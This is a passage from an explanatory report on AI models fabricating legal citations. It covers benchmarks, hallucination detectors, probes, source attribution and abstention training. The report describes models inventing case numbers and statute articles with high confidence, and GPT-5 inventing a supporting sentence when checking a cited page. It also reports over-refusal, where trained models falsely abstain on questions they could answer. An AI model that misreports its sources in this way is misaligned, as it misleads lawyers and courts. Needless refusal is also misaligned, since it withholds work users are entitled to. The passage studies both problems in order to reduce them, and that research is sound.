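| Name and number belong to different cases | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 97.1% |
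| Wrong pinpoint | 830 F.3d at 514 becomes 830 F.3d at 511 | 18.2% |
| Inaccurate quotation | "carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" | 82.6% |
| Misstated holding | A point about "these rules" becomes one about "any private policies" | 84.0% |

GPT-5 found 82.8% of errors of all types with its tools and 63.1% without them. But more than half of the passages it flagged with tools were not errors in the answer key, so a lawyer would spend a lot of time on false alarms. A few of those flags were useful because they caught more than ten typing errors that the original human authors had missed.

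The perfect score on non-existent citations calls for some caution because the researchers deliberately made these citations implausible. In the table's example, the fake citation is to volume 446 of a fourth series of the California Reporter, though *Noland*, decided in 2025, is in volume 336 of the third. Models usually invent more believable citations. The implausibility shouldn't matter much to an agent that looks up every citation, but it makes the task easier for a model working from memory.

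The result for pinpoints is very poor, and no other model did much better. It comes from few examples, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute the poor result to the databases rather than the model in a blog post about the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Free copies of US opinions often lack the page numbers of the printed reporter, so the agent can have the full text of a case and still be unable to tell what is on page 511.

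### Checking a page that the model can read

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a workshop paper from the ICML machine learning conference, removed that obstacle. It tested 14 model configurations on citations from court opinions and legal briefs. The model received a passage with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the passage.

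When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the change 93% to 100% of the time. When he kept the case and changed only the page, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5 detected 55.5% of the page changes in opinions and 77.0% in briefs. Both rates are well above its 18.2% in LePhantomCite, so missing page numbers probably explain much of its low score there. However, the two tests use different passages and page changes, and the database can't explain the remaining errors.

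One passage cites a Third Circuit case for the view that courts must analyse statements "in context". The quotation is on page 364, but Verma gave GPT-5 page 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, wrote that the page explicitly made the point, and supplied a sentence that wasn't there. It gave this kind of assurance for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. The models seem to accept a page because it is about the right dispute, without checking that it contains the particular point.

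Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words really appeared on the page. They caught more wrong pages but also rejected more good ones:

| Model, on court opinions | Wrong pages caught | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5%, then 51.5% | 4.1%, then 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5%, then 68.8% | 11.6%, then 16.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5%, then 82.6% | 43.7%, then 64.2% |

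GPT-4o-mini has the best result in the first column, but with the stricter instructions it rejected nearly two-thirds of the good citations. Recall means little without a false-alarm rate, because a checker that rejected everything would catch every wrong page.

True recall may be somewhat higher than these figures because neighbouring pages often discuss the same point, so an altered pinpoint can still be right by accident. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the expected labels 84% to 88% of the time.

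The invented assurances are the most worrying part for the *Malcolm* user. If models misreport a page they are given, a user has little reason to trust a model's account of what the Second Circuit "expressly" held when its only source is the treatise.

### When the database is missing the case

A lookup can prove that a citation exists, but a failed lookup may only mean that the database is incomplete. The LePhantomCite test set contained 129 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it searched beyond CourtListener. For example, when CourtListener had no record of 1996 WL 451054, the agent searched the web and found the number in a document from a University of Michigan archive.

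Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how badly this can distort a published rate. He put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models, extracted the statute articles from their 400 answers, and looked for each article in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. Any article missing from the database counted as fabricated.

He did this with two versions of the database, built about ten weeks apart. The smaller one held about 467,000 citation records and the larger one about 331 million. With the smaller version, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be fabricated. With the larger one, the rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%.

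Ovcharov models the effect with a simple formula. If courts have cited an article *k* times and the database contains a random fraction *p* of all citations, the chance that the article appears in the database at all is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The smaller database held about 0.14% as many records as the larger one. At that rate, an article with 5,000 citations is almost certain to appear, and one with 1,000 citations appears about 76% of the time. An article with 100 citations appears only 13% of the time, so it would usually be counted as fabricated. Real databases don't collect decisions at random, but when Ovcharov simulated a database of the smaller size, the results were within about two percentage points of the original scores.

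Ovcharov checked flagged citations against a separate register of legislation to see which version was right. The smaller database had flagged 54 different articles cited by a fifth system, LEX Chat, and all 54 were real. LEX Chat isn't among the four models in the comparison because it searches the same body of court decisions that the database came from. In the first version of his paper, Ovcharov took the 54 false alarms as a sign that the detector was cautious, but he now concludes that the flags carried no information about fabrication.

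The four compared models gave 1,654 citations in total, of which the smaller database rejected 386 and the larger one 4. (The percentages above are averages over answers, so they don't match these totals exactly.) Two of the four citations rejected by the larger database were clear fabrications, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. Another was a real article of the Labour Code that no court decision in the database had cited. The last, Article 261 of the same code, may have been repealed, but Ovcharov could not determine whether it had.

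The models also ranked differently with the smaller database, where Claude Haiku 4.5 came first instead of third. Neither ranking means much, because the differences between models were within the margin of error. With only 100 questions, the larger database left almost no errors to compare, and the errors counted with the smaller one mostly reflected gaps in the database.

This matters more for case law, which free databases cover less completely than statutes. Databases are most likely to miss rarely cited judgments, which a model is also least likely to have memorised. If a model appears to fabricate more citations to obscure cases, the cause may be the model's poor recall, the database's poor coverage or both. The safest approach is to leave uncertain citations out of the count or check them by hand.

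*NitiBench+* (2026) tests 33 models on Thai law and excludes any citation that can't be checked against its collection of statutes. Working from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited, compared with 14.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash and 11.1% for a version of GLM with extra legal training. Most of the invented citations across all models named a law that doesn't exist, and two small Nemotron models produced most of those.

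The 0.2% fabrication rate is impressive, but it measures only whether the cited section exists. A model that answers a question about theft by citing a real section on fraud is not counted as fabricating. The rate also excludes references without a section number, including those where a model names the right law but withholds the number.

### Asking for the number of a named law

The closest test to the *Malcolm* request concerns legislation. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a named law covers a given subject. The two laws were the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles, and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43. The prompt offered "unsure" and "no such article" as answers, so no model had to guess. When a model abstained on a question that had a right answer, Alrajeh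 marked the abstention as incorrect but reported it separately from fabrications.

On these direct questions, the models got 94% to 100% right for the GDPR. For the Saudi law, they got 7% to 40% right and gave a wrong article 60% to 77% of the time. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. The Saudi law has so few articles that a random guess would be right about 2% of the time, so the weakest model did only slightly better than chance.

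The wrong answers were hard to spot. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong article numbers were within three of the right one. The models also repeatedly cited certain articles wrongly, including Article 13 twelve times and Article 7 ten times. Across both laws, 91% of the fabrications came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so a user who relied on that confidence would have accepted most of them.

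Alrajeh also included questions with no right answer, such as which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. That deadline is instead in the regulations made under the law. Models correctly declined 89.3% of such questions about the GDPR but only 50.0% of those about the Saudi law. They therefore abstained less reliably on the law they had learned less well, where users most need them to abstain.

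The study is small. Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers because of usage limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 55 of them, so its 40% on the Saudi law is based on roughly ten questions. The three models are also not the strongest available, and the NitiBench+ results suggest that stronger ones might do much better.

Even so, this is the only one of these tests that names a legal source, asks for a missing identifier, and explicitly lets the model abstain. In LegalCiteBench, the model has to come up with the authorities itself, identify a case from its facts, or check a citation given in the question. Liu and colleagues' drafting prompts and Ovcharov's questions leave the choice of sources to the model, while Verma supplies both the citation and the page.

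Alrajeh's test did not control what the models had read. A model might have trained on the full Saudi law and failed to retain the article numbers, or it might have seen only law-firm notes that explain the rules on consent or data transfers without giving the article numbers. Both cases could produce the same wrong answer, but only the second is commentary-only support. None of these tests can distinguish the two cases, so none measures how often a model would invent a number for *Malcolm* after reading only the treatise.

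## Finding out what the model knows and where it learned it

A model can withhold the right citations only if some signal separates the citation numbers it knows from those it guesses. Several signals do this moderately well, though most of the tests were done outside law. None shows whether a number came from the judgment itself or from a treatise footnote. Finding that out requires a different kind of training or a search of the training data.

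### The probability of the digits

A language model writes in short pieces of text called *tokens* and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model is about to write the *Malcolm* citation and gives volume 995 a probability of 95%, then page 346 a probability of 90%. The whole number gets 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. A model that knows only the year might give the same volume 8% and the same page 0.2%, which comes to 0.016%. (These figures are made up, as are the sampled citations below.)

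Only the digits should count, because including the near-certain "F.2d" in an average would make a guess look better than it is.

A model can also give a low probability to a citation it knows. *Noland*, for example, has two correct citations, and a model that knows both might split its probability evenly between them. A measure called *semantic entropy* corrects for this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups. For case law, the grouping would need a table of parallel citations, because nothing in 114 Cal.App.5th 426 and 336 Cal. Rptr. 3d 897 shows that they refer to the same case.

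*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested such signals on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it produced. Perplexity and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of about 0.81 on short trivia answers and 0.71 on long ones. A request for just a citation is closer to the trivia questions, and a request for a whole brief is closer to the long answers.

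### Ten answers to one question

A user who can't see the probabilities can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Here are ten answers to the *Malcolm* request from each of two imaginary models:

| Model | Ten sampled citations | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the number | 995 F.2d 346 (seven times), 995 F.2d 364, 995 F.2d 436, 993 F.2d 346 | 70% |
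| Read only the treatise paragraph | 991 F.2d 512 (twice), 987 F.2d 633, 988 F.2d 1157, 990 F.2d 44, 991 F.2d 88, 993 F.2d 220, 995 F.2d 348, 995 F.2d 1103, 996 F.2d 817 | 20% |

Entropy puts a number on the spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is each distinct answer's share of the ten. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, and ten different ones give 3.32. The first model scores 1.36 and the second 3.12. A simpler rule would be to give the citation only if at least six of the ten answers agree. Under this rule, the first model would give the right number and the second would abstain.

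The answers have to match exactly. The second model's volumes all fall between 987 and 996 because it can roughly infer the volume from the year. A tester who counted nearby volumes as agreement would mistake knowledge of the date for knowledge of the citation.

UK neutral citations need a higher threshold than two matching answers. If a court hands down 60 judgments in a year, ten random guesses at the serial number have a 55% chance of including at least one matching pair. Models also don't guess at random. Alrajeh's models repeatedly gave the same wrong articles of the Saudi law, and a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer can pass any test of agreement.

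Naser ran each request for academic references three times. Of the references that a model gave at least twice, 88.9% matched a real publication, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once. Titles were also more likely to match when two models gave them (87.4%) than when only one did (16.5%).

The true gaps are probably smaller. Of the references Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% fell just short of the threshold for matching a known publication, and 71 of the 75 near-matches checked were real. Naser's prompts also let the models choose what to cite, so repetition partly measures how famous a work is. By contrast, the *Malcolm* user has already chosen the case, and only the number is in doubt.

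### Questions about the reference

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models about references the models had just produced. Six models each listed 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and an exact-title search on Bing determined which were real. The researchers then asked the same model ten times whether each reference exists and took the share of "yes" answers as the score. They adapted this direct question partly from Kadavath and colleagues (2022). They also tested the model indirectly by asking three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the reference, and the model scored how far the lists of authors overlapped.

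GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles. The best direct question separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.878 for the indirect question. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining the two worked best for every model. Neither question was much use with the smaller Llama models.

The indirect question fails when an invented title resembles a real one. *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* doesn't exist, but GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

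This weakness matters a great deal for a case known only from commentary. Suppose the model has invented a number for *Malcolm* and is then asked which court decided the case. It will answer "the Second Circuit" every time, because the treatise paragraph names the court, so the check will miss the invented number. The question has to start from the number instead, for example by asking which case begins at 995 F.2d 348. A model that made the number up should name different cases in different sessions.

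Such a check would also reject some numbers the model knows, since a model that can recall the number from the name may not be able to recall the name from the number. Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar problem with real titles whose authors the model couldn't recall.

### Training a detector

A developer can also train an add-on to predict whether the model will answer a citation question correctly. The developer asks the model thousands of citation questions with known answers, records how often it gets each one right, and trains the add-on to predict that rate from the question alone. The system can then abstain before writing any digits.

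The add-on could learn a shortcut. Models know the citations of Supreme Court cases better than those of trial court rulings, so an add-on that only recognised famous cases would score well on average. But it would fail on a much-discussed case whose citation the model never saw.

A *probe* reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The known-name features described earlier respond to the name of the case, but a probe can also produce a score at the digits themselves:

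p = σ(w · h + b)

At each token, *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one layer. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the token is part of something invented. A citation's score is the highest score among its tokens, so one doubtful page number is enough to flag it.

Obeso and colleagues trained such probes on long answers in which Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, had labelled each name, date and reference as supported or not. On Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on trivia and 0.87 on long answers. Also training small additions to the model's layers raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.90. The training prompts included questions about landmark court cases and requests for references, but the scores were measured on general questions.

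On long answers, the better probe caught 72% of the invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. In the earlier example of 80 identifiers, 20 of them fabricated, it would catch about 14 fabrications and withhold 6 correct citations. The user would get 54 correct citations and 6 fabrications, so the share of fabrications would fall from 25% to 10%. Monitoring loses more correct answers when the questions are harder. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the unmonitored model got less than 30% of its attempted answers right, and reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of those right answers.

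Obeso and colleagues labelled an item as invented when Claude couldn't find enough information about it. This is reasonable for famous people and places, but a probe trained on case law labelled this way could learn to flag real judgments that are hard to find online. The labels were also noisy. A human reviewer agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate check with planted errors, the labelling caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

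Probes also work on answers written by other models, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from their own model. A probe in an open model could therefore screen citations from a closed one. But it would measure whether the open model recognises the citation, which is weak evidence of what the closed model learned.

### A number can be certain and second-hand

Suppose forty law-firm notes cite *Malcolm* as 995 F.2d 346, but the training text doesn't include the opinion itself. The model gives the same number ten times out of ten and assigns its digits high probabilities, and a good probe detects no problem. These signals are correct because the model does know the number, but anything it says about the holding is still second-hand.

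Conversely, a model may have trained on the opinion without its reporter citation, in which case it can only guess the number. A user could not distinguish the two cases by setting a threshold on any of these signals.

A model also appears certain when it repeats an error that commentators copied from each other. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish *grounded* statements, which the training text supports, from correct ones. The false claim that people use only 10% of their brains is grounded if the training text presents it as true. If all forty notes had copied the misprint 995 F.2d 364, the model would give the wrong number with the same confidence.

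### Teaching a model to name its sources

One way to find out where a model learned a fact is to train it to name the source document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an ID made from surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for one about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. They trained a small model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents and their IDs. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the matching IDs, and tested it on the other half.

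The position of the ID made a large difference. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely named the right source. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had linked the ID to the document as a whole and not to each fact in it. When the ID followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers, but this made the training text about 80% longer. A single ID at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the ID.

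With random eight-digit IDs, the score fell to 39.8%. Reporter citations are more like these than like the surname IDs.

The software let the model output only IDs that appeared in training, so it could name the wrong document but never a non-existent one. A legal tool could do the same with a list of real citations. This would prevent invented numbers, but a model that had to guess would give the real number of another case.

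Citing the right source is harder with real documents. Each fact in the invented biographies appeared in only one document, whereas the holding of *Malcolm* may appear in the opinion, the treatise and forty law-firm notes. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and some invented documents, and had the models cite them by title. When the title followed the text in training, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's citations were right on questions about the scientific papers. Repeating the title after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done, raised this only to 2.5%.

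Huang and colleagues generated questions and answers that gave the model practice both in recalling facts from a title and in naming the title a fact came from. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6%, but it required seven times as much synthetic text as original text.

They also tested GPT-4.1, which scored 93 out of 100 for answer accuracy on the scientific papers and zero for its citations. GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the Qwen models could choose only from titles in the collection, while GPT-4.1 had to produce titles unaided.

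A separate test on the invented documents compared recognising a source with citing it. Repeating the documents in training raised the share that the model could name from their full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy in naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the practice questions, the model could name 95.2% of the documents from their full text and named the source of its own answer correctly 54.2% of the time. So a model that can supply the right citation at the end of an opinion may still fail to give it when a user asks.

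A system that names the wrong paper two times out of three is too unreliable to tell a user "I know this from a treatise". Distinguishing a judgment from commentary should be easier than naming the exact document, and a developer could tag legal texts by type instead of by title. Both experiments required naming the exact document, so they don't show how well identifying only the type would work.

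### Searching an open corpus

If a model's training data is public, researchers can look up what it contained. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine built for this purpose. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all copies of 995 F.2d 346 are next to each other, and the engine counts them by finding the first and the last. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The engine covers four open collections with about 5 trillion tokens in total and can also find documents that contain several strings at once, such as a case name and its number.

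*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) adapts the engine to start from a model's answer. It finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

OLMoTrace isn't well suited to case citations because it ignores matches with a full stop in the middle. It would probably split 995 F.2d 346 after the "F", so a direct search with infini-gram is the better choice. OLMoTrace's developers also warn that a match doesn't prove that the document caused or supports the answer.

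### Sorting cases into the four states

Three searches would place most cases in one of the four states of knowledge. The first looks for the name of the case in its usual forms. The second looks for documents that contain both the name and the number. The third checks whether long sentences from the beginning, middle and end of the opinion appear together in one document.

| Name | Name and number together | Opinion's sentences together | State |
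|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found or not found | Found | Primary text |
| Found | Found | Not found | Identifier, but only in commentary |
| Found | Not found | Not found | Commentary without the identifier |
| Not found | Not found | Not found | Nothing |

Researchers could use the labels to test whether familiarity makes fabrication more likely. They could pick three groups of cases: those that about 20 documents discuss without giving the number, those that about 20 documents discuss with the number, and those that the corpus never mentions. If a familiar name switches off refusals, an open model trained on that corpus should fabricate numbers more often for the first group than for the unmentioned cases.

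A developer who wants to fine-tune a model on these labels also needs to know what the model can recall, and could find out by asking it for each citation ten times. The model should withhold a number that is in the corpus but comes up in only one answer out of ten.

Researchers could also create the commentary-only situation by inventing a judgment, writing commentary about it with or without its number, and training an open model further on that text. They would then control everything the model has seen about that judgment. But invented text is more uniform than real text, and relying on it alone would be risky. Putting an ID after every sentence, for example, worked well on invented biographies but barely helped on real papers.

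The corpus search has obstacles of its own:

- **Closed corpora.** Outsiders can't run these searches on a closed model's training data. Agrawal and colleagues used web search as a substitute, which is reasonable for article titles. For a judgment, a web search can show that the text is online, but not that the model trained on it.
- **Quotations.** A law review article may quote half a page of *Malcolm*, and a casebook may print most of the opinion. This is why the search needs sentences from different parts of the text. An edited opinion in a casebook will still be hard to classify.
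- **Duplicates.** Fifty copies of one law-firm note look like wide discussion of a case. They should count as one source when measuring how much commentary there is, though the repetition may still help a model memorise the number.
- **Small differences in the text.** Exact search misses "995 F. 2d 346" with an extra space, and one scanning error can hide a sentence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem in computer code, where OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer passages once someone had renamed the variables.
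- **Shared names.** An appeal and the trial ruling under review often have the same name, so commentary on one can look like commentary on the other.

Some cases will therefore remain uncertain. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) addresses the same problem in checking academic references. It uses a separate class for references that the evidence can't settle, and a separate code for those whose only error is the identifier. For legal test items, researchers could use the code to mark answers that describe *Malcolm* correctly but give the wrong number, and the class to identify unsettled cases and leave them out of training and testing.

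## Training on examples of withholding

To create training data, a developer can test which citations a model recalls by asking it each question several times and sorting the questions by whether it answers correctly. The training target is the right answer for questions the model can answer and an admission that it doesn't know for the rest. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these targets and tests it on new questions.

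In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate one written answer per question, while in preference training it sees two answers to the same question and learns to favour one. The main experiments used general trivia, so their numbers are only a rough guide to what to expect with case citations.

### The first three methods

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once. Their main version keeps the right answer in the target and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". This would handle the *Malcolm* request poorly, because it teaches the model to give the number with a hedge instead of withholding it.

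A second version replaces the answer with an admission of ignorance. After this training, LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, answered 44% of a set of questions about facts such as people's citizenship, and got 87.1% of those right. An ordinary fine-tuned copy answered every question and got 66.5% right. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the training reduced wrong answers from about 33 to 6 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers from about 67 to 38.

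Some of the admissions were false. One trained model answered that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, but he is known to have died in Paris. The list of 16 phrases used in training includes "There is no known case." If a lawyer asked for the citation to *Malcolm*, that reply would mean that the case doesn't exist.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Their simplest version treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. This is far too lenient for citations, since a model could count as knowing a citation that it fabricates nine times out of ten. A better version, Multisample, trains on all ten samples but replaces each wrong answer with a refusal. A question the model gets right three times out of ten then appears in training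 three times with the answer and seven times with a refusal.

Of the questions that the model couldn't answer before or after training, the Multisample version declined 67.7%, the simplest version declined 47.7%, and the untrained model, given only an instruction, declined 33.8%. The Multisample version also declined 15.9% of the questions that the model got right before training.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) set the strictest threshold. They counted a question as known only if the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat got it right ten times out of ten. The model did so on 45% of the test questions. The table gives shares of all test questions.

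| Method | Right answers | Justified refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Preference training | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

The supervised model answered only 6.0% of the questions incorrectly, but it falsely abstained on another 19.2%. These false abstentions made up more than two-fifths of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time.

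Preference training reduced this problem because it also teaches the model when not to refuse. If the model knows the answer to a question, the right answer is preferred to "I don't know". If it doesn't, "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer the model itself produced. But on a second set of questions, taken from Google searches, the supervised model did better, with a total of 69.9% compared with 66.5% for the preference-trained model.

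### Labels have to fit the model

Suppose Llama can recall the *Malcolm* citation but Mistral can't. If a developer trains Llama on labels made for Mistral, Llama learns to withhold a number it could have given correctly. If only Mistral can recall the number, Llama learns to guess it. These labels don't correspond to anything inside Llama, so it can fit them only by picking up patterns in the questions.

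Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels from Mistral and Baichuan. Its right answers fell from 28.6% to 18.4% with Mistral's labels and 8.9% with Baichuan's, and its false abstentions rose from 19.2% to 27.7% and 36.4%. But the borrowed labels also included more refusals, which would make any model more cautious, so the mismatch between the labels and Llama's own knowledge may explain only part of the drop.

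An experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, avoids this problem. They trained three copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia:

| Training targets | Behaviour as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More and more refusals |
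| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | About the same rate of refusals throughout |

The last two copies were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the copy whose refusals matched the gaps in its own knowledge learned when to refuse. A legal developer would therefore have to test each new model again, because it will know a different set of citations.

### Fine-tuning on text full of citations

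Developers of legal models also fine-tune on briefs and opinions without sorting the citations by whether the model knows them. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this could teach a model to fabricate. When a model can't predict the answer to an unfamiliar question, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what such answers usually look like, which Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess".

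In an experiment with multiple-choice questions, the target answer for unfamiliar training questions was B for half and C for the other half. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the trained model came to giving B and C a 50% chance each.

If a brief has 20 citations and the model knows 12 of them, it can't predict the numbers in the other eight, but it can learn that an unfamiliar case name is followed by a volume, a reporter and a page. After training on thousands of such briefs, it would by default invent a correctly formatted citation for a case like *Malcolm*. This is an inference, since Kang and colleagues did not train on briefs.

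Training for long enough to memorise the eight numbers has a different cost. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on mixtures of facts that it knew and facts that it had got wrong in all 170 attempts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, it became worse at recalling what it already knew:

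accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

Accuracy is the percentage of test questions answered correctly. *Known* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *unknown* is the same for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has fitted the unknown ones too.

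Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it didn't know. When they stopped training early, it got 95.6% of the test questions whose answers it had known best right, but after 50 passes through the data it got only 55.8%. Repeatedly training a model on thousands of new citations could therefore damage its recall of the ones it already knew.

Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this. They fine-tuned a copy of their model only on correct answers, about a quarter of which the model was very unlikely to know. The copy's accuracy fell to 87.7% on 1,000 questions that the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning.

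*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. This may help explain the damage. In legal text, the model could attach the *Malcolm* number to another case.

Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, as does removing the unknown facts, which barely affected the performance of Gekhman and colleagues' model. A developer can't easily remove every paragraph of a brief that contains an unknown citation, but could leave the citation's digits out of the training loss, so that the model reads them without being trained to produce them. Zhang and colleagues already treat questions this way, computing the loss only on the answers.

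The fine-tuning data also needs some requests for citations the model doesn't know, with target responses that withhold the number. If unknown citations are only removed from the data, the model doesn't learn what to do when a user asks for one.

### One training item for each state

Suppose a model's training text puts four real cases in the four states of knowledge described earlier, one in each, and the model can reliably recall the first two citations. For each case, the request is "What is the citation for this case?"

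| State | Case | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary text | *Park v. Kim* | 91 F.4th 610, with a description based on the opinion if useful |
| Identifier, but only in commentary | *Noland v. Land of the Free* | 114 Cal.App.5th 426, with a note that any description comes from commentary |
| Commentary without the identifier | *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* | No number. A 1993 Second Circuit decision on the joint trial of asbestos claims, as described in commentary |
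| Nothing | *Dolberry v. Jakob* | No number and no description, because the model doesn't recognise the case |

The early methods would use the same target response for *Malcolm* and *Dolberry*. Cheng and colleagues used "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge", followed by a statement of uncertainty. That response is accurate for *Dolberry*, but for *Malcolm* it is misleading and leaves out what the model learned from the treatise.

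If the blind-guess explanation is right, training only on items like *Malcolm* would teach the model to respond to any unfamiliar case by leaving out the number and describing what the commentary says, so it would invent the commentary on *Dolberry*. The *Dolberry* items are meant to teach it to leave out the description as well. Their targets shouldn't claim that the case doesn't exist, because it does, and a model can't tell a real case it never saw from an invented one.

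The description of *Malcolm* should come from the model's own answers, after a lawyer has checked them. If the developer copied it from a treatise, the target might contain facts the model doesn't know, and training on it would then encourage the guessing it is meant to prevent. Cheng et al. and Yang et al. followed the same principle when they used the models' own correct answers as targets for questions the models could answer.

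*Park* and *Noland* are the hardest pair to distinguish when labeling, because the model gives the right number for both. To tell them apart, the developer needs the corpus search or the invented judgments described earlier.

### Pairs that differ only in whether the number is known

A model could learn to withhold the citation of every obscure case. Suppose a training set has 1,000 famous cases, of which the model knows 950 citations, and 1,000 obscure ones, of which it knows 100. The rule "answer if the case is famous, otherwise withhold" matches 1,850 of the 2,000 labels, or 92.5%. But a model that follows this rule also withholds the 100 obscure citations it knows, which are probably the ones a lawyer is least likely to remember.

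Contrast pairs make a case's fame useless as a shortcut. The developer finds two cases from the same court and year, with similar subjects and about the same amount of commentary, where the model reliably gives the citation for one and never gives it for the other. The requests have the same wording, and the target answers differ only in whether they include the citation. A rule based on fame treats both cases alike, so it gets only one of them right.

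A pair of examples can also ask two questions about the same case. The model should answer "Which court decided *Malcolm*?" but withhold the number when asked for the citation. This would address the risk, suggested by Ferrando and colleagues' work, that a familiar name stops the model from refusing.

Invented judgments can be matched most closely with each other. A developer could write the same kind of commentary about two of them and include a citation for only one. A second copy of the model would get the same text, but with a citation for the other judgment instead. Any difference in the answers would then come from whether the citation was included rather than from the case.

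To test the result, the developer should count a pair as passed only if the model gives the known number and withholds the unknown one. A model that always answers or always refuses passes no pairs, and one that decides by coin toss passes, on average, no more than a quarter of them.

A serious objection to contrast pairs is that they deliberately give similar questions opposite targets, which *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies as a cause of false abstention. If the model represents two questions similarly but is trained to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other, it may learn to refuse both.

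The pairs can therefore help only if something inside the model distinguishes the two cases. The developer can check this beforehand with a probe. If the probe can't separate known from unknown citations, the pairs will probably just make the model more cautious. It also makes sense to use only clear cases, such as a citation the model gets right at least nine times out of ten and one it never gets right.

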